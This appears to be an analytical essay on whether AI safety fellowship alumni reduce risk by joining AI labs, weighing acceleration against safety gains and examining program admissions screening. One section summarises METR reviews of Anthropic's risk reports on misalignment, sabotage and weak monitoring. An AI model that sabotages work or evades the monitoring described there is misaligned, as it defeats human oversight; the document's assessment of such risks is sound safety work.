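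As Christiano and Carlsmith show, pessimism about alignment doesn't settle whether joining a safety team reduces risk. Another hire makes no difference if the problem is so easy that labs will solve it anyway, or if it can't be solved in the time available. An added researcher matters most when success is possible but far from assured.

Critics of lab jobs also tend to place a higher value on extra time to prepare for AI. Suppose an extra year would raise the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points. A safety researcher who raises that chance by 0.01 points would then break even if their work also brought AI forward by about 18 hours. If the extra year were worth only 1 point, the break-even speedup would be more than three and a half days. Christiano estimated that his own early work, including RLHF, sped AI up by only a few days. An ordinary safety hire presumably has a much smaller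 effect, perhaps an hour or less, so joining would reduce risk under these assumptions unless the 0.01-point estimate is far too high.

People also disagree about whether the world could stop AI development. Critics of lab jobs say that many policymakers are privately worried, that the American public supports regulation, and that a crisis could change politics quickly. They would rather see technically trained people prepare proposals for governments. Carlsmith supports coordinated limits on AI development but doesn't want to rely on them alone. A pause would allow more time for safety research, but somebody would still have to do that research, and he thinks company staff can also help bring a pause about.

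Bengio doesn't quite fit either side. He wants a slowdown but doubts that regulation will arrive in time, so his call for people to leave depends largely on his confidence that nonprofits such as LawZero can develop safer AI. An engineer who doesn't share that confidence could agree with what he writes about the labs and still see little reason to leave.

### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

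This is strong evidence against assuming that safety staff will get the resources a lab promises or have much say over its priorities. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist. If the two of them couldn't secure what the team needed, a recent program graduate would have had little chance of doing so.

It is weaker evidence about lab jobs in general. Leike later led similar research at Anthropic, so he evidently didn't think all safety teams were useless. We also don't know how OpenAI's models would have turned out without the superalignment team. One researcher on the team might have produced a valuable method even as its leaders were losing the argument over resources, while another's work might have made no difference.

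### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Even Anthropic, where so many safety researchers have chosen to work, raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in August 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's best guess was that "low" was right. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

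A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also based its reassurance partly on what the models couldn't yet do. A critic can fairly say that even the lab with the best reputation for safety hasn't built protections that outsiders would trust with a much stronger model. A defender can reply that this is why the lab needs more safety researchers, because limited capabilities will stop protecting anyone as the models improve.

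The review can't be used to decide between them, because METR estimated the level of risk, not how much higher it would have been with a smaller safety team. METR would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had employed one more or one fewer alignment researcher. The assessment was also fairly quick and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

A second review, in November, gives some support to people who would rather work outside AI companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could greatly speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR could question Anthropic's judgment in public partly because its reviewers didn't work there, but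 it also needed extensive private data that someone inside the company had to collect.

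## Can a capabilities or product job reduce risk?

Most jobs at AI companies are not on safety teams. 80,000 Hours judges in its guide to these companies that the overwhelming majority of roles speed up progress toward transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly). Researchers and engineers do this directly, while people in sales, recruiting or fundraising do it by helping the company succeed.

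Some people who worry about AI take capabilities or product jobs. They may hope to learn skills for later safety work or to influence their colleagues, or they may think someone else would do the job if they didn't. Others want to strengthen the company they consider most responsible, or plan to give away much of what they earn.

80,000 Hours published its guide in June 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024. Despite smaller edits since, the guide still lists the leading companies as of summer 2024 and says transformative AI could plausibly arrive "in the next few decades". Many people in the field now expect it within years, which weakens the case for any plan whose benefits come only late in a career.

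The guide's rule of thumb is to avoid work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI" while nobody knows how to build such systems safely. 80,000 Hours thinks the rule is reasonable but doesn't think it should settle every case. For ordinary research, business and operations jobs, it advises readers to join a company only if they trust its leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about helping it.

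It also thinks some of this work does more harm than the rest. Training larger models on more data probably speeds up AI the most. Fine-tuning models and building applications probably do less, although a good product attracts investment that pays for the next model.

In the 2023 version, 80,000 Hours thought many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could be beneficial. It reserved its strongest warning for a few kinds of work, such as marketing, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient. The revised guide extends that warning to most jobs at the labs. It also discusses events at OpenAI between the two versions, including the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal and the departures from the superalignment team.

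### Learning skills for later safety work

Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make someone's later work more effective. 80,000 Hours considers frontier AI companies among the best places to get it. The organization also argues that career capital can matter more than direct impact for junior employees, who don't yet achieve much and have decades left to use what they learn.

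Before writing the guide, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* gives their answers in full. One thought that people early in their careers should probably take a lab job if it suited them better than their other options. This adviser expected their new skills to do more good than their junior work did harm, even if capabilities research is fairly harmful. The adviser's exceptions were mostly senior jobs, such as raising money or generating excitement about a lab's results, which speed up AI and teach little that a safety organization needs.

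MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organizations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Even organizations with money couldn't take on many juniors. Someone who spent five years at a lab and returned to safety work able to lead a team would be more useful than another beginner.

But the interviews also suggest that a capabilities job is an indirect way to qualify. Employers most wanted to hire people they had worked with or whom a trusted safety researcher could recommend. They also valued "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions. A pretraining engineer learns to handle large systems and may develop good taste in training methods, but won't necessarily meet anyone who can vouch for their judgment about safety.

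*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post that answers "No" to all of them, questions whether labs are good places to learn. Labs set such a high bar for machine-learning researchers that anyone they hire can probably already do good research elsewhere. Turnover is high, teams are chaotic and new hires get little direct mentoring. The objection is stronger for research jobs than for ordinary engineering jobs, and it doesn't apply to contacts or savings, which people can gain at a lab even if they learn nothing new.

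The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts joining a lab to do safety work if the work is legitimate and won't end up serving capabilities. But in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he told his hosts that their advice on lab jobs was "very wrong". He objected to people building the dangerous technology themselves to gain career capital or have a good influence.

Spending two years learning at a lab before moving to safety work is also harder to justify if powerful AI is near. That would leave 18 years for safety work if powerful AI is 20 years away, but only two if it is four years away, and the person's work at the lab would make it arrive sooner.

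### One author among 6,000

One of the anonymous advisers argued that a single capabilities researcher does very little harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would have increased that number by about 0.017%. The adviser thought the benefits would probably be much larger, since the person might learn from other fields, influence an AI company or go on to lead a new area of safety research.

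One way to estimate the harm from a capabilities job is to work out how much sooner it brings powerful AI. Suppose AI advances in proportion to the number of researchers, and someone works on capabilities for two years before moving to safety. They add two researcher-years to a field that does 6,000 a year, so powerful AI arrives 2/6,000 of a year sooner, or about three hours. If an extra year of preparation would raise the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points, losing three hours would lower it by about 0.0017 points. To reduce risk overall, the person's later safety career would have to raise that chance by at least 0.0017 points more than going straight into safety would have.

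Three hours is a short time, but a lab hire differs from the average conference author. Many conference authors study problems that have little to do with the most powerful models, while a lab gives its researchers far more computing power than a typical university does and puts their improvements straight into its next model. Another adviser similarly wrote that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large amount of the field's total progress.

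| Who spends two years on capabilities | How much sooner powerful AI arrives | Safety gain needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| An average author among 6,000 | 3 hours | 0.0017 points |
| One of 1,000 people who do all the work that matters | 18 hours | 0.01 points |
| Someone with 20 times the average author's effect | 2.4 days | 0.033 points |
| Someone whose one insight saves six months | 6 months | 2.5 points |

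The figures 1,000 and 20 are invented. The last row uses an example from a third adviser, who thought revealing such an insight to an employer would probably do net harm. Defenders of safety-team roles attribute a gain of 0.01 points to an extraordinary researcher. An average author would need only a sixth of that gain to make up for two years of capabilities work, but someone with 20 times the effect would need more than three times the 0.01 points.

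Many people can also reason the same way. If 600 people each spend two years on capabilities because one person makes almost no difference, together they bring powerful AI forward by 73 days. That alone doesn't refute the argument, because they would also bring 600 sets of skills back to safety. But the benefits probably grow more slowly than the harm. The safety field has few senior jobs and not many new research areas to lead, so the 600th person to return would be much less useful than the first.

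The adviser warned that the calculation doesn't apply to large labs or funders, whose decisions affect many people at once. For the same reason, a training program shouldn't use it to dismiss the harm done by all its alumni, even if each of them could use it individually.

The adviser's conclusion also depended on a belief that shortening the time to powerful AI now does fairly little harm to safety. A fourth adviser disagreed because some alignment problems may have to be solved in sequence, however many people work on them. In that adviser's example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study or 10 years with it, and disaster comes 5 years after such AI is invented. Those 5 years are enough to solve half the problem, so the other half needs 10 years of work before the invention. Anything that brings the invention closer therefore takes away time that more researchers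 can't replace.

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

80,000 Hours doesn't find it a very strong argument that refusing a lab job is pointless because so many others apply. Hiring isn't perfectly accurate, but the person who gets the offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and so will do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talented people, in which case a new employee adds to the work instead of taking someone's place.

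The size of the effect therefore depends on whether the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose a lab has only one opening, its first-choice candidate would get 10% more done than the runner-up, and the runner-up would leave AI if not hired. If the first-choice candidate accepts, they add a tenth of a researcher to capabilities work. If the lab would hire both, accepting adds a whole researcher. The same is roughly true if the runner-up takes a job at a competitor that is also short of staff.

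The forum post that answered "No" points out that this defense works best for people who are no better than their replacements. Its author wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job". Replaceability also undermines some of the other defenses, because an employee can't both strengthen the company much and be easy to replace.

Even if the runner-up would have done the same work, a capabilities or product job can be worth taking for what the person does besides that work. They could donate money the runner-up might have kept, or change the company's culture, since the runner-up might have cared less about safety.

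*thoughts on agi organizations and capabilities work* argues that a person can give humanity more time by choosing not to shorten it, without anyone else's agreement. This would be wrong if a perfect substitute would always take the job, but it is right to some extent whenever the substitute is worse or doesn't exist.

80,000 Hours adds a moral objection. Most people think there is a strong case against doing harmful work oneself, even if it would happen anyway.

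### A worried colleague on a capabilities team

Safety staff can warn their colleagues about danger, but a capabilities researcher might have more standing with the people who build the models. Some defenders of capabilities jobs think if worried people quit, labs would replace them with people who are almost as skilled but much less concerned. One defender guessed that a campaign to shame researchers into leaving would slow AI by 1% and reduce the field's awareness of risk by 10%.

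Critics reply that this overlooks what the worried people could do with the same effort if they left, such as campaigning, advising governments or doing safety research. Awareness also reduces risk only if it changes a decision, so a team whose members privately expect disaster but work at the same speed is no safer than one whose members are unworried.

One of the anonymous advisers would support taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. Another said that employees should spend at least 95% of their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism from a high performer is taken more seriously. This is sensible advice for being heard, but an employee who follows it has to do a lot of effective capabilities work first.

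A third adviser cared most about whether leading labs could trust one another enough to agree on limits. That adviser would accept a capabilities job if the person could honestly lower by 1% one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it, but thought 0.1% might be too little. In the adviser's view, people who can't tell whether they are having such an effect should avoid capabilities research altogether, which would rule it out for most recent program graduates.

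*What just happened?* is more pessimistic about the audience, arguing that immediate incentives steer almost every capabilities researcher and keep them from seriously considering unconventional strategies. This is a sweeping claim about thousands of people, but if it is even half true, lunch conversations won't achieve much unless somebody also changes what the company rewards.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best recent evidence for having worried people on capabilities teams. He had spent three years working on pretraining, rather than on a safety team, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and two months later he was still arguing for slower development, at Stanford (Grayson, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, 2026).

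Coxon's experience building the models surely made people listen. To get it, he spent three years on what was, by his own view of the danger, the most directly harmful part of the process. But a capabilities job may not have been necessary to be heard. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety as the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

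### Helping the most responsible company

80,000 Hours makes its main exception for companies that people have good reason to trust. An unusually responsible lab could share safety methods, warn the world about dangers it finds and keep less careful companies from taking the lead. If it needs powerful models to do these things, even an ordinary engineer there could reduce risk by helping it stay ahead.

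In a discussion of *safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic employee used this argument to defend their own capabilities work. They thought the work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, but they saw the acceleration as a downside and would have preferred AI to advance five to ten times more slowly. They would probably quit if a large fraction of people at other labs felt the same way, since everyone could then slow down together, but they didn't think enough people did.

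This position is more careful than trusting one's employer, because it includes a condition for leaving. But it's hard to know from inside one company what people at the others would do. An engineer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could think the same about their own lab, and then all three would speed up while waiting for each other. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

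The difference between companies also has to be large. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60% if the responsible company leads and 50% if a rival does. An engineer who raises the responsible company's chance of leading by 0.1 percentage points raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 points. If an extra year adds 5 points, that gain would offset about 18 hours of acceleration. But 0.1 points is a lot for one employee. If 2,000 colleagues each contributed as much, their total would be 200 points, when the maximum possible is 100.

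If the gap between the companies were 1 point instead of 10, the same engineer could afford less than two hours.

People disagree about how big the gap is. When 80,000 Hours revised its guide, the monitoring site AI Lab Watch rated Anthropic best at avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. Carlsmith still thought in 2025 that Anthropic was probably good for the world. But in February 2026, according to The Korea Times, Anthropic removed a promise to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners.

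A promise to stop is valuable mainly because commercial pressure makes stopping difficult. A company may have good reasons to drop such a promise, such as when rivals would carry on without it. Defenders of Anthropic argue that competitors who don't believe in the risks would welcome a slowdown there and recruit its staff. But anyone who took a capabilities job at Anthropic because of the promise should now reconsider.

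80,000 Hours advises applicants to judge a company by costly commitments, such as large spending on safety, and to be careful about relying on its staff's opinions of it. Most employees who praise their company are sincere, but people who distrusted it were less likely to join or stay.

### Giving the money away

Lab jobs pay enough for donations to matter. A commenter under Carlsmith's announcement put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Ignoring taxes, someone who gave half of that would donate $275,000 a year. If that paid for one safety researcher at a nonprofit, the donor would add as many people to safety work as to capabilities work.

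Under Kidd's 2023 guess that one safety researcher offsets 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers, a median capabilities researcher whose donations fund one safety researcher would do much more good than harm. But if the donor worked on pretraining and did 20 times the harm of a median researcher, the harm would be two to four times the benefit. An office manager or lawyer who donated the same amount would probably have a better case than either researcher, because their work speeds up AI less.

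Equity can be worth much more than salary. An Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's post that the company adds $3 for every dollar relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. On those terms, an early employee with $1 million in shares could direct $2 million to charity by giving away half, while a later employee could direct $500,000 by giving away a quarter.

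Money isn't always what safety organizations lack, so these sums don't justify treating every lab job as a fundraising job. According to the MATS Research interviews, a shortage of supervisors limited hiring even where funding existed. An experienced engineer who could supervise three people might help a nonprofit more by joining it than by donating to it. Donations are more useful where money is the constraint, such as when an organization needs computing power or when a new one already has leaders.

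Shares in an AI company are worth most if AI transforms the economy, which is also when safety work would be most urgent. But private shares can be hard to sell, and money that arrives after the most important decisions won't influence them. One reader of Carlsmith's post was disappointed that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with an earlier chance to sell. The Anthropic employee answered that colleagues had made substantial plans, many of them confidential, that would start to show results the following year.

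Large gifts from lab employees could also make safety organizations reluctant to criticize the labs, whatever the donors intend.

### Product work that makes models safer

Some product work needs none of these defenses because it puts safety research into practice. MATS Research found that labs separate safety research from production implementation. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and implementers build the successful ones into models the public uses.

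The second job is hard because implementers have to improve one behavior without making others worse. A company has no use for a method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests if the model also becomes worse at coding, gets facts wrong or stops following harmless instructions. According to MATS Research, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab, because only the labs have the production systems.

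An engineer on a product team may do more for safety than a researcher whose paper nobody applies. In the five groups of alumni jobs, this engineer belongs with the safety-team roles because their work aims directly at reducing risk, though sorting alumni by job title would probably put them in product work.

New program graduates can't easily get these jobs, though. Labs mostly fill them with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. They also want senior skills that take years in industry to develop. Fellows from outside have a better chance of joining a research team, especially if they specialize in an area such as testing language models. For someone determined to do implementation, an ordinary engineering job at a lab may be the most realistic way in.

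That is a good argument for a product job only if the engineer makes the move. They may spend years improving an app while waiting for a suitable opening. The implementation can also make a model easier to sell, as RLHF did, so the disagreement about other lab safety work applies to it too.

MATS Research reports that organizations want fellows to practice working in large, shared codebases like the ones companies use. That practice would help more fellows turn safety research into working protections, but it would also make them better candidates for other engineering jobs at a lab.

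### Taking the job without planning to

People can end up in capabilities or product work without deciding that it would reduce risk. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. An applicant who has spent months looking for safety work may accept, expecting to transfer to safety work later. Commercial openings are also becoming more common. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, which help a company sell its products.

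A safety job can also turn into product work after someone has started. A manager may ask an alignment researcher to fix a problem in a model that is about to launch, then make more requests like it, each perhaps reasonable, until they take up most of the researcher's time. 80,000 Hours tells employees to notice such changes and act on them, but a new hire has little power to keep refusing.

Pay makes it harder to leave. Companies often encourage employees to stay, at least for the first few years, by making them wait to fully own their shares (vesting). Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees had to stay six months before any shares vested. He left after four months and gave up his equity there, but kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios noted that researchers from other companies, particularly Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

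Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic equity despite the conflict of interest. He wanted to be able to donate, support a family and pay for his own future projects, and said he might give the shares up later. Another Anthropic employee, who had considered irrevocably committing all their equity to donations, thought holding it barely affected their decisions. They worried more about being swayed by their social circle, their secure and prestigious job, and their wish to avoid hurting people's feelings. A skeptic replied that people can't be aware of everything that influences them.

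Both could be right, and the social pressures would remain even if labs paid everyone in cash.

Value drift is a change in someone's goals caused by their surroundings and incentives rather than by good arguments. One anonymous adviser described how it might happen. Someone joins a lab to learn about capabilities, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. Eventually they decide the risk is overblown, without having heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another adviser noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected this was partly due to wishful thinking and conformity.

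In at least one secondhand account, the effect wore off after someone left. This person had joined OpenAI after much soul-searching, convinced they were doing good alignment work. According to a friend, within a few months of quitting, the person was horrified by concerns they had dismissed while working there.

Lab employees see evidence that outsiders don't, and some of it could reasonably make them less worried, so a change of mind isn't always drift. Carlsmith didn't want to rule out learning from his colleagues. It helps to write down one's views and conditions for quitting before starting, because one then has to explain any later change. 80,000 Hours also recommends keeping friends outside the company, staying in touch with the safety community and being financially ready to leave. Its 2023 guide suggested saving at least six to twelve months' expenses.

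There don't seem to be any published figures on how many people move from capabilities work back to safety, though first-person accounts show that people do switch into safety. *switching to ai safety* (2024) describes making the switch while keeping some distance from the safety community and easing into it. But people who switch have a reason to write about it, while someone who planned to leave a lab after two years and is still there after five probably won't announce it.

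If MATS has about 45 alumni in capabilities work, it could use its alumni records to check how many earlier fellows took such jobs and then returned to safety, how long they stayed and what they did afterwards. If a third had returned and were now leading safety teams, the case for career capital would be much stronger than if only one or two had.

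## Can programs select people who will stay in safety work?

A program can try to keep its alumni out of capabilities work by admitting people who are unlikely to want it. Programs recruit through safety communities, ask for prior study, question applicants about their motives and check their references. Some also pay less than industry. These methods probably screen out some people who mainly want a job at a lab, but no program seems to have published a comparison of applicants' stated motives with where they worked years later.

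### The barriers MATS set up

In his 2023 reply to critics, Kidd said MATS tried to attract people motivated by reducing catastrophic risk. It advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and on the job boards of 80,000 Hours and AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. To show that scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, Kidd cited 381 answers to a question on the summer 2023 interest form about how people had heard of MATS. But the answers were not limited to people MATS later admitted, and how people heard of a program is only weak evidence of what motivates them.

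MATS also made itself less attractive than comparable industry programs. Its grants were well below what the median scholar could earn as an industry intern, though well above academic pay. Applicants had to answer complex questions about AI safety in earnest and know about as much as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals. Kidd contrasted this with MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp for alignment, which had no such requirement. A month into the in-person program, scholars had to submit a plan that named the danger they were working on and explained how their project was supposed to reduce it.

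Kidd didn't say whether fewer MATS alumni than MLAB alumni had gone into capabilities work, so the contrast shows only that MATS was stricter. An engineering bootcamp has a reason to be less strict. Good engineers who have read nothing about AI safety are unlikely to enter the field on their own, so a program may change their careers more than it changes the careers of people who already know the arguments.

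One reader thought MATS should drop these barriers because everyone already knew that AI was the best field for money and status. MATS replied that the fairly easy access it offered to mentors from the labs could attract ambitious AI researchers with no particular interest in safety. It had started to advertise more widely, including on Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok, but didn't plan to select less strongly for motivation. It also worried about founders who might win over new funders with "AI safety" projects that only made AI easier to sell.

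### What programs ask for now

MATS has since relaxed some of its requirements. For summer 2026, its ideal applicant was strongly motivated to work in AI safety and knew as much as someone who had taken a BlueDot course (MATS, 2026). But it encouraged people who didn't meet all the criteria to apply. It also shortened the first form, which most applicants could finish in one or two hours. For winter 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* states that applicants don't need prior AI safety experience.

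MATS has also raised its stipend, from $12,000 in summer 2025 to $15,000 a year later, and will pay $19,200 for 12 weeks in winter 2027, plus housing and weekday meals. The stipend is still far less than a lab pays, but taking it is no longer much of a financial sacrifice for a graduate student.

ARENA is the most explicit about wanting people who will stay in safety. The first selection criterion in its report on the summer 2026 bootcamp is applicants' "likelihood to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development". It still advertises in fairly narrow channels. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview, and ARENA wants them to understand how they could best contribute to technical safety. It received 571 applications for a bootcamp that 26 people completed, so it can be selective, but it doesn't explain how it judges who is likely to stay.

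The Astra Fellowship, a program of about six months at Constellation in Berkeley, pays $8,400 a month. For machine-learning research, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists coding ability, initiative, fast learning and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, but not motivation, though interviewers may well ask about it. The criteria in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* come closer to testing commitment, since the strongest applicants should have "deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI". Both streams require two references and encourage applicants to include someone from Constellation's network.

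BlueDot Impact is much more open. In *Technical AI Safety*, it describes a free 30-hour course for researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers, and tells anyone who doesn't quite fit to apply anyway. An older guide, *Am I the right fit for BlueDot’s courses?*, left applicants to judge for themselves whether they cared about the future of humanity and would change careers for it. This light screening is reasonable for a short course that teaches little a pretraining team would pay for, but ARENA has more reason to be careful.

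The application for the MATS Residency, a separate program for longer projects, has the most searching questions. MATS asks for a work plan with a theory of change and judges it above all by how much it could reduce catastrophic risk. Every applicant must also say what they would do if they didn't get a place, and applicants on one track must explain where they want to be after the program. A single founder could do a lot of harm, so it makes sense that people who want to start an organization must say what evidence would make them revise or stop the project and, where relevant, how they would handle research that others could misuse.

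### Scoring applicants' beliefs

MATS also seems to have tested applicants' beliefs directly, according to the unsigned analysis of its admissions. The analysis is not on MATS's website, and MATS doesn't appear to have confirmed it publicly. It is probably genuine, because it appears to draw on internal records and describes a cohort of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the same numbers as in MATS's *Summer 2026*.

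According to the analysis, applicants on the experimental research track were scored 50% on research skill, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. MATS measured intent separately by asking applicants to rank AI risks and scoring each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. It also asked which kinds of AI safety activities they had taken part in, and for how long.

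*B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, one part of the analysis, compared these answers with mentors' choices. Mentors listed 15.1% of applicants with belief scores in the top fifth as people they might take, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had done barely predicted mentors' choices, but this measure counted doing one serious project the same as signing up for one easy course.

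The analysis calls the ranking question a cheap and effective screen. It may be, but the result shows only that the question helps predict whom mentors will choose, and mentors choose people for many reasons besides commitment. Strong researchers may also do well on the question because they know more about AI risk. In *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the belief score added little to the skills score. In pairs of final-stage applicants where mentors had listed only one, the skills score ranked the listed applicant higher 68% of the time. Adding the belief score raised this to about 71%, with a margin of error wide enough to include no improvement.

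Mentors should learn more about fellows' motives by working with them for months. In earlier cohorts, mentors rated fellows on "mission alignment" as well as research execution, domain skill and knowledge of AI safety. According to the MATS analysis, the four ratings rose and fell together, probably because mentors who were impressed by someone's research rated everything else highly too. A high rating for mission alignment may therefore mostly reflect the quality of the fellow's work.

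A better test would compare motives at admission with later jobs. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists a review score for "AI safety motivation" in the two cohorts before summer 2026. MATS could check whether people with low scores were more likely to go into capabilities work. But only about 120 fellows have complete records, and if a tenth of them took capabilities jobs, the comparison would depend on about 12 people.

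### What a screen costs

Even a fairly accurate screen rejects many people who would never have worked on capabilities. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and 100 of them would later do capabilities work. A screen rejects 60 of those 100, but it also wrongly rejects 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. That leaves 760 applicants, of whom 40 would go into capabilities:

40 / (40 + 720) = 5.3%

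The screen reduces the share of future capabilities researchers from 10% of applicants to about 5% of those who pass, but three quarters of the people it rejects would not have gone into capabilities work. This tradeoff depends heavily on how common future capabilities researchers are among the applicants. The table uses the same screen throughout.

| Share of 1,000 applicants who would do capabilities work | Share after the screen | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected |
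|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 12 | 196 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 60 | 180 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 180 | 140 |

A policy fellowship whose applicants rarely have the skills for capabilities work is probably closest to the first row. It would turn away about 16 harmless applicants for each future capabilities researcher it screened out. A well-paid engineering program with famous mentors and wide advertising could be closer to the last row.

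Whether the screen is worthwhile depends on what the wrongly rejected people would have done. Suppose an online course has room for everyone, and all 60 people it rightly rejects would have gone into capabilities only because of the course. At Kidd's break-even ratio of 5 to 10, keeping those 60 out is worth 6 to 12 safety researchers. If the course would have brought more than 12 of the 180 wrongly rejected people into safety, the screen did more harm than good. But if the 60 would have joined pretraining teams and each done 20 times the median harm, keeping them out is worth 120 to 240 safety researchers. The screen would then be worthwhile unless the course would have brought at least 120 of the 180 into safety.

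A program with few places loses much less. If it picks 120 people at random from those who pass, about 6 will go into capabilities work instead of 12. Someone else takes the place of each person it wrongly rejects, so it loses only the difference between the people it rejected and their replacements. That difference may be small for most places, but large if one of the 180 would have founded an organization like Apollo Research.

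### Learning the expected answers

Applicants can find out what answers programs are looking for. BlueDot Impact promotes its technical course partly as preparation for MATS, Astra, ARENA and other fellowships. In 2026, Pivotal Research and BlueDot held an online session, *Inside Pivotal*, that offered guidance on "what strong fellowship applicants actually look like". People who reapply to MATS already have some experience with the application form.

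This is mostly good. People should know what a program is for before they apply, and someone who takes a course to improve their chances may come to care about the subject. But the course also makes it easier to give the right answers without meaning them. In the example, suppose preparation helps future capabilities researchers so much that the screen rejects only 30 of the 100 instead of 60, while still rejecting 180 others. Future capabilities researchers would then make up almost 9% of those who pass, hardly less than with no screen.

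MATS bans AI-written applications for its main program unless a particular test allows them, and monitors for them. This makes it harder to produce a convincing theory of change without thinking about it, but doesn't stop anyone from memorizing one. References are harder to prepare for. MATS sends referees its own questions, and someone who has worked with an applicant for a year may know what the applicant talks about when nobody is assessing them. In the MATS analysis, references from AI safety organizations were the kind most strongly associated with selection, but newcomers don't have them.

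In late 2025, a critic argued that MATS had become so attractive that it was drawing people who mainly wanted highly paid machine-learning jobs. The critic thought half of MATS's fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS disagreed, pointing out that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic replied that one would expect the rate to fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons.

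The critic is right that a low acceptance rate doesn't show good judgment about motives. MATS could reject 96% of applicants and still favor ambitious people who interview well. The placement figures also don't show that tougher competition has kept more alumni in the field. In its August 2026 call for applicants, MATS reported that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, down from the earlier 80% of those who graduated before 2025. The newer alumni have had less time to find jobs, so the drop isn't evidence that selection got worse.

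### Who can afford low pay

Low pay discourages people who want money now, but not necessarily those who want it later. Suppose someone gives up $30,000 of internship income to spend a summer with a mentor from Anthropic. If this gets them a job there at $550,000 a year, they earn the money back in three weeks. An ambitious person with savings might gladly accept the lost income, while someone who cares deeply about AI risk but has children or debts might have to turn the program down.

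Programs can reduce the problem by covering costs without paying a salary. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food for its four or five weeks. Participants would still have to pay rent at home and might lose several weeks' wages. Participants in ML4Good's bootcamps pay for their own travel, with some help for those in need (ML4Good, 2026). This matters less for a camp of about nine days than it would for a three-month fellowship.

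MATS's higher stipend should let more people attend who couldn't have afforded to before. It also removes some of the protection Kidd described in 2023, though that protection was always weak if low pay mostly selected people with savings.

### Selecting for agreement

Scoring applicants against a reference order rewards agreement with whoever wrote it. An applicant who has thought hard about AI and concluded that the usual priorities are wrong could score lower than one who copied them from a reading list. In 2023, MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views. Scoring applicants on agreement with experts works against that advice.

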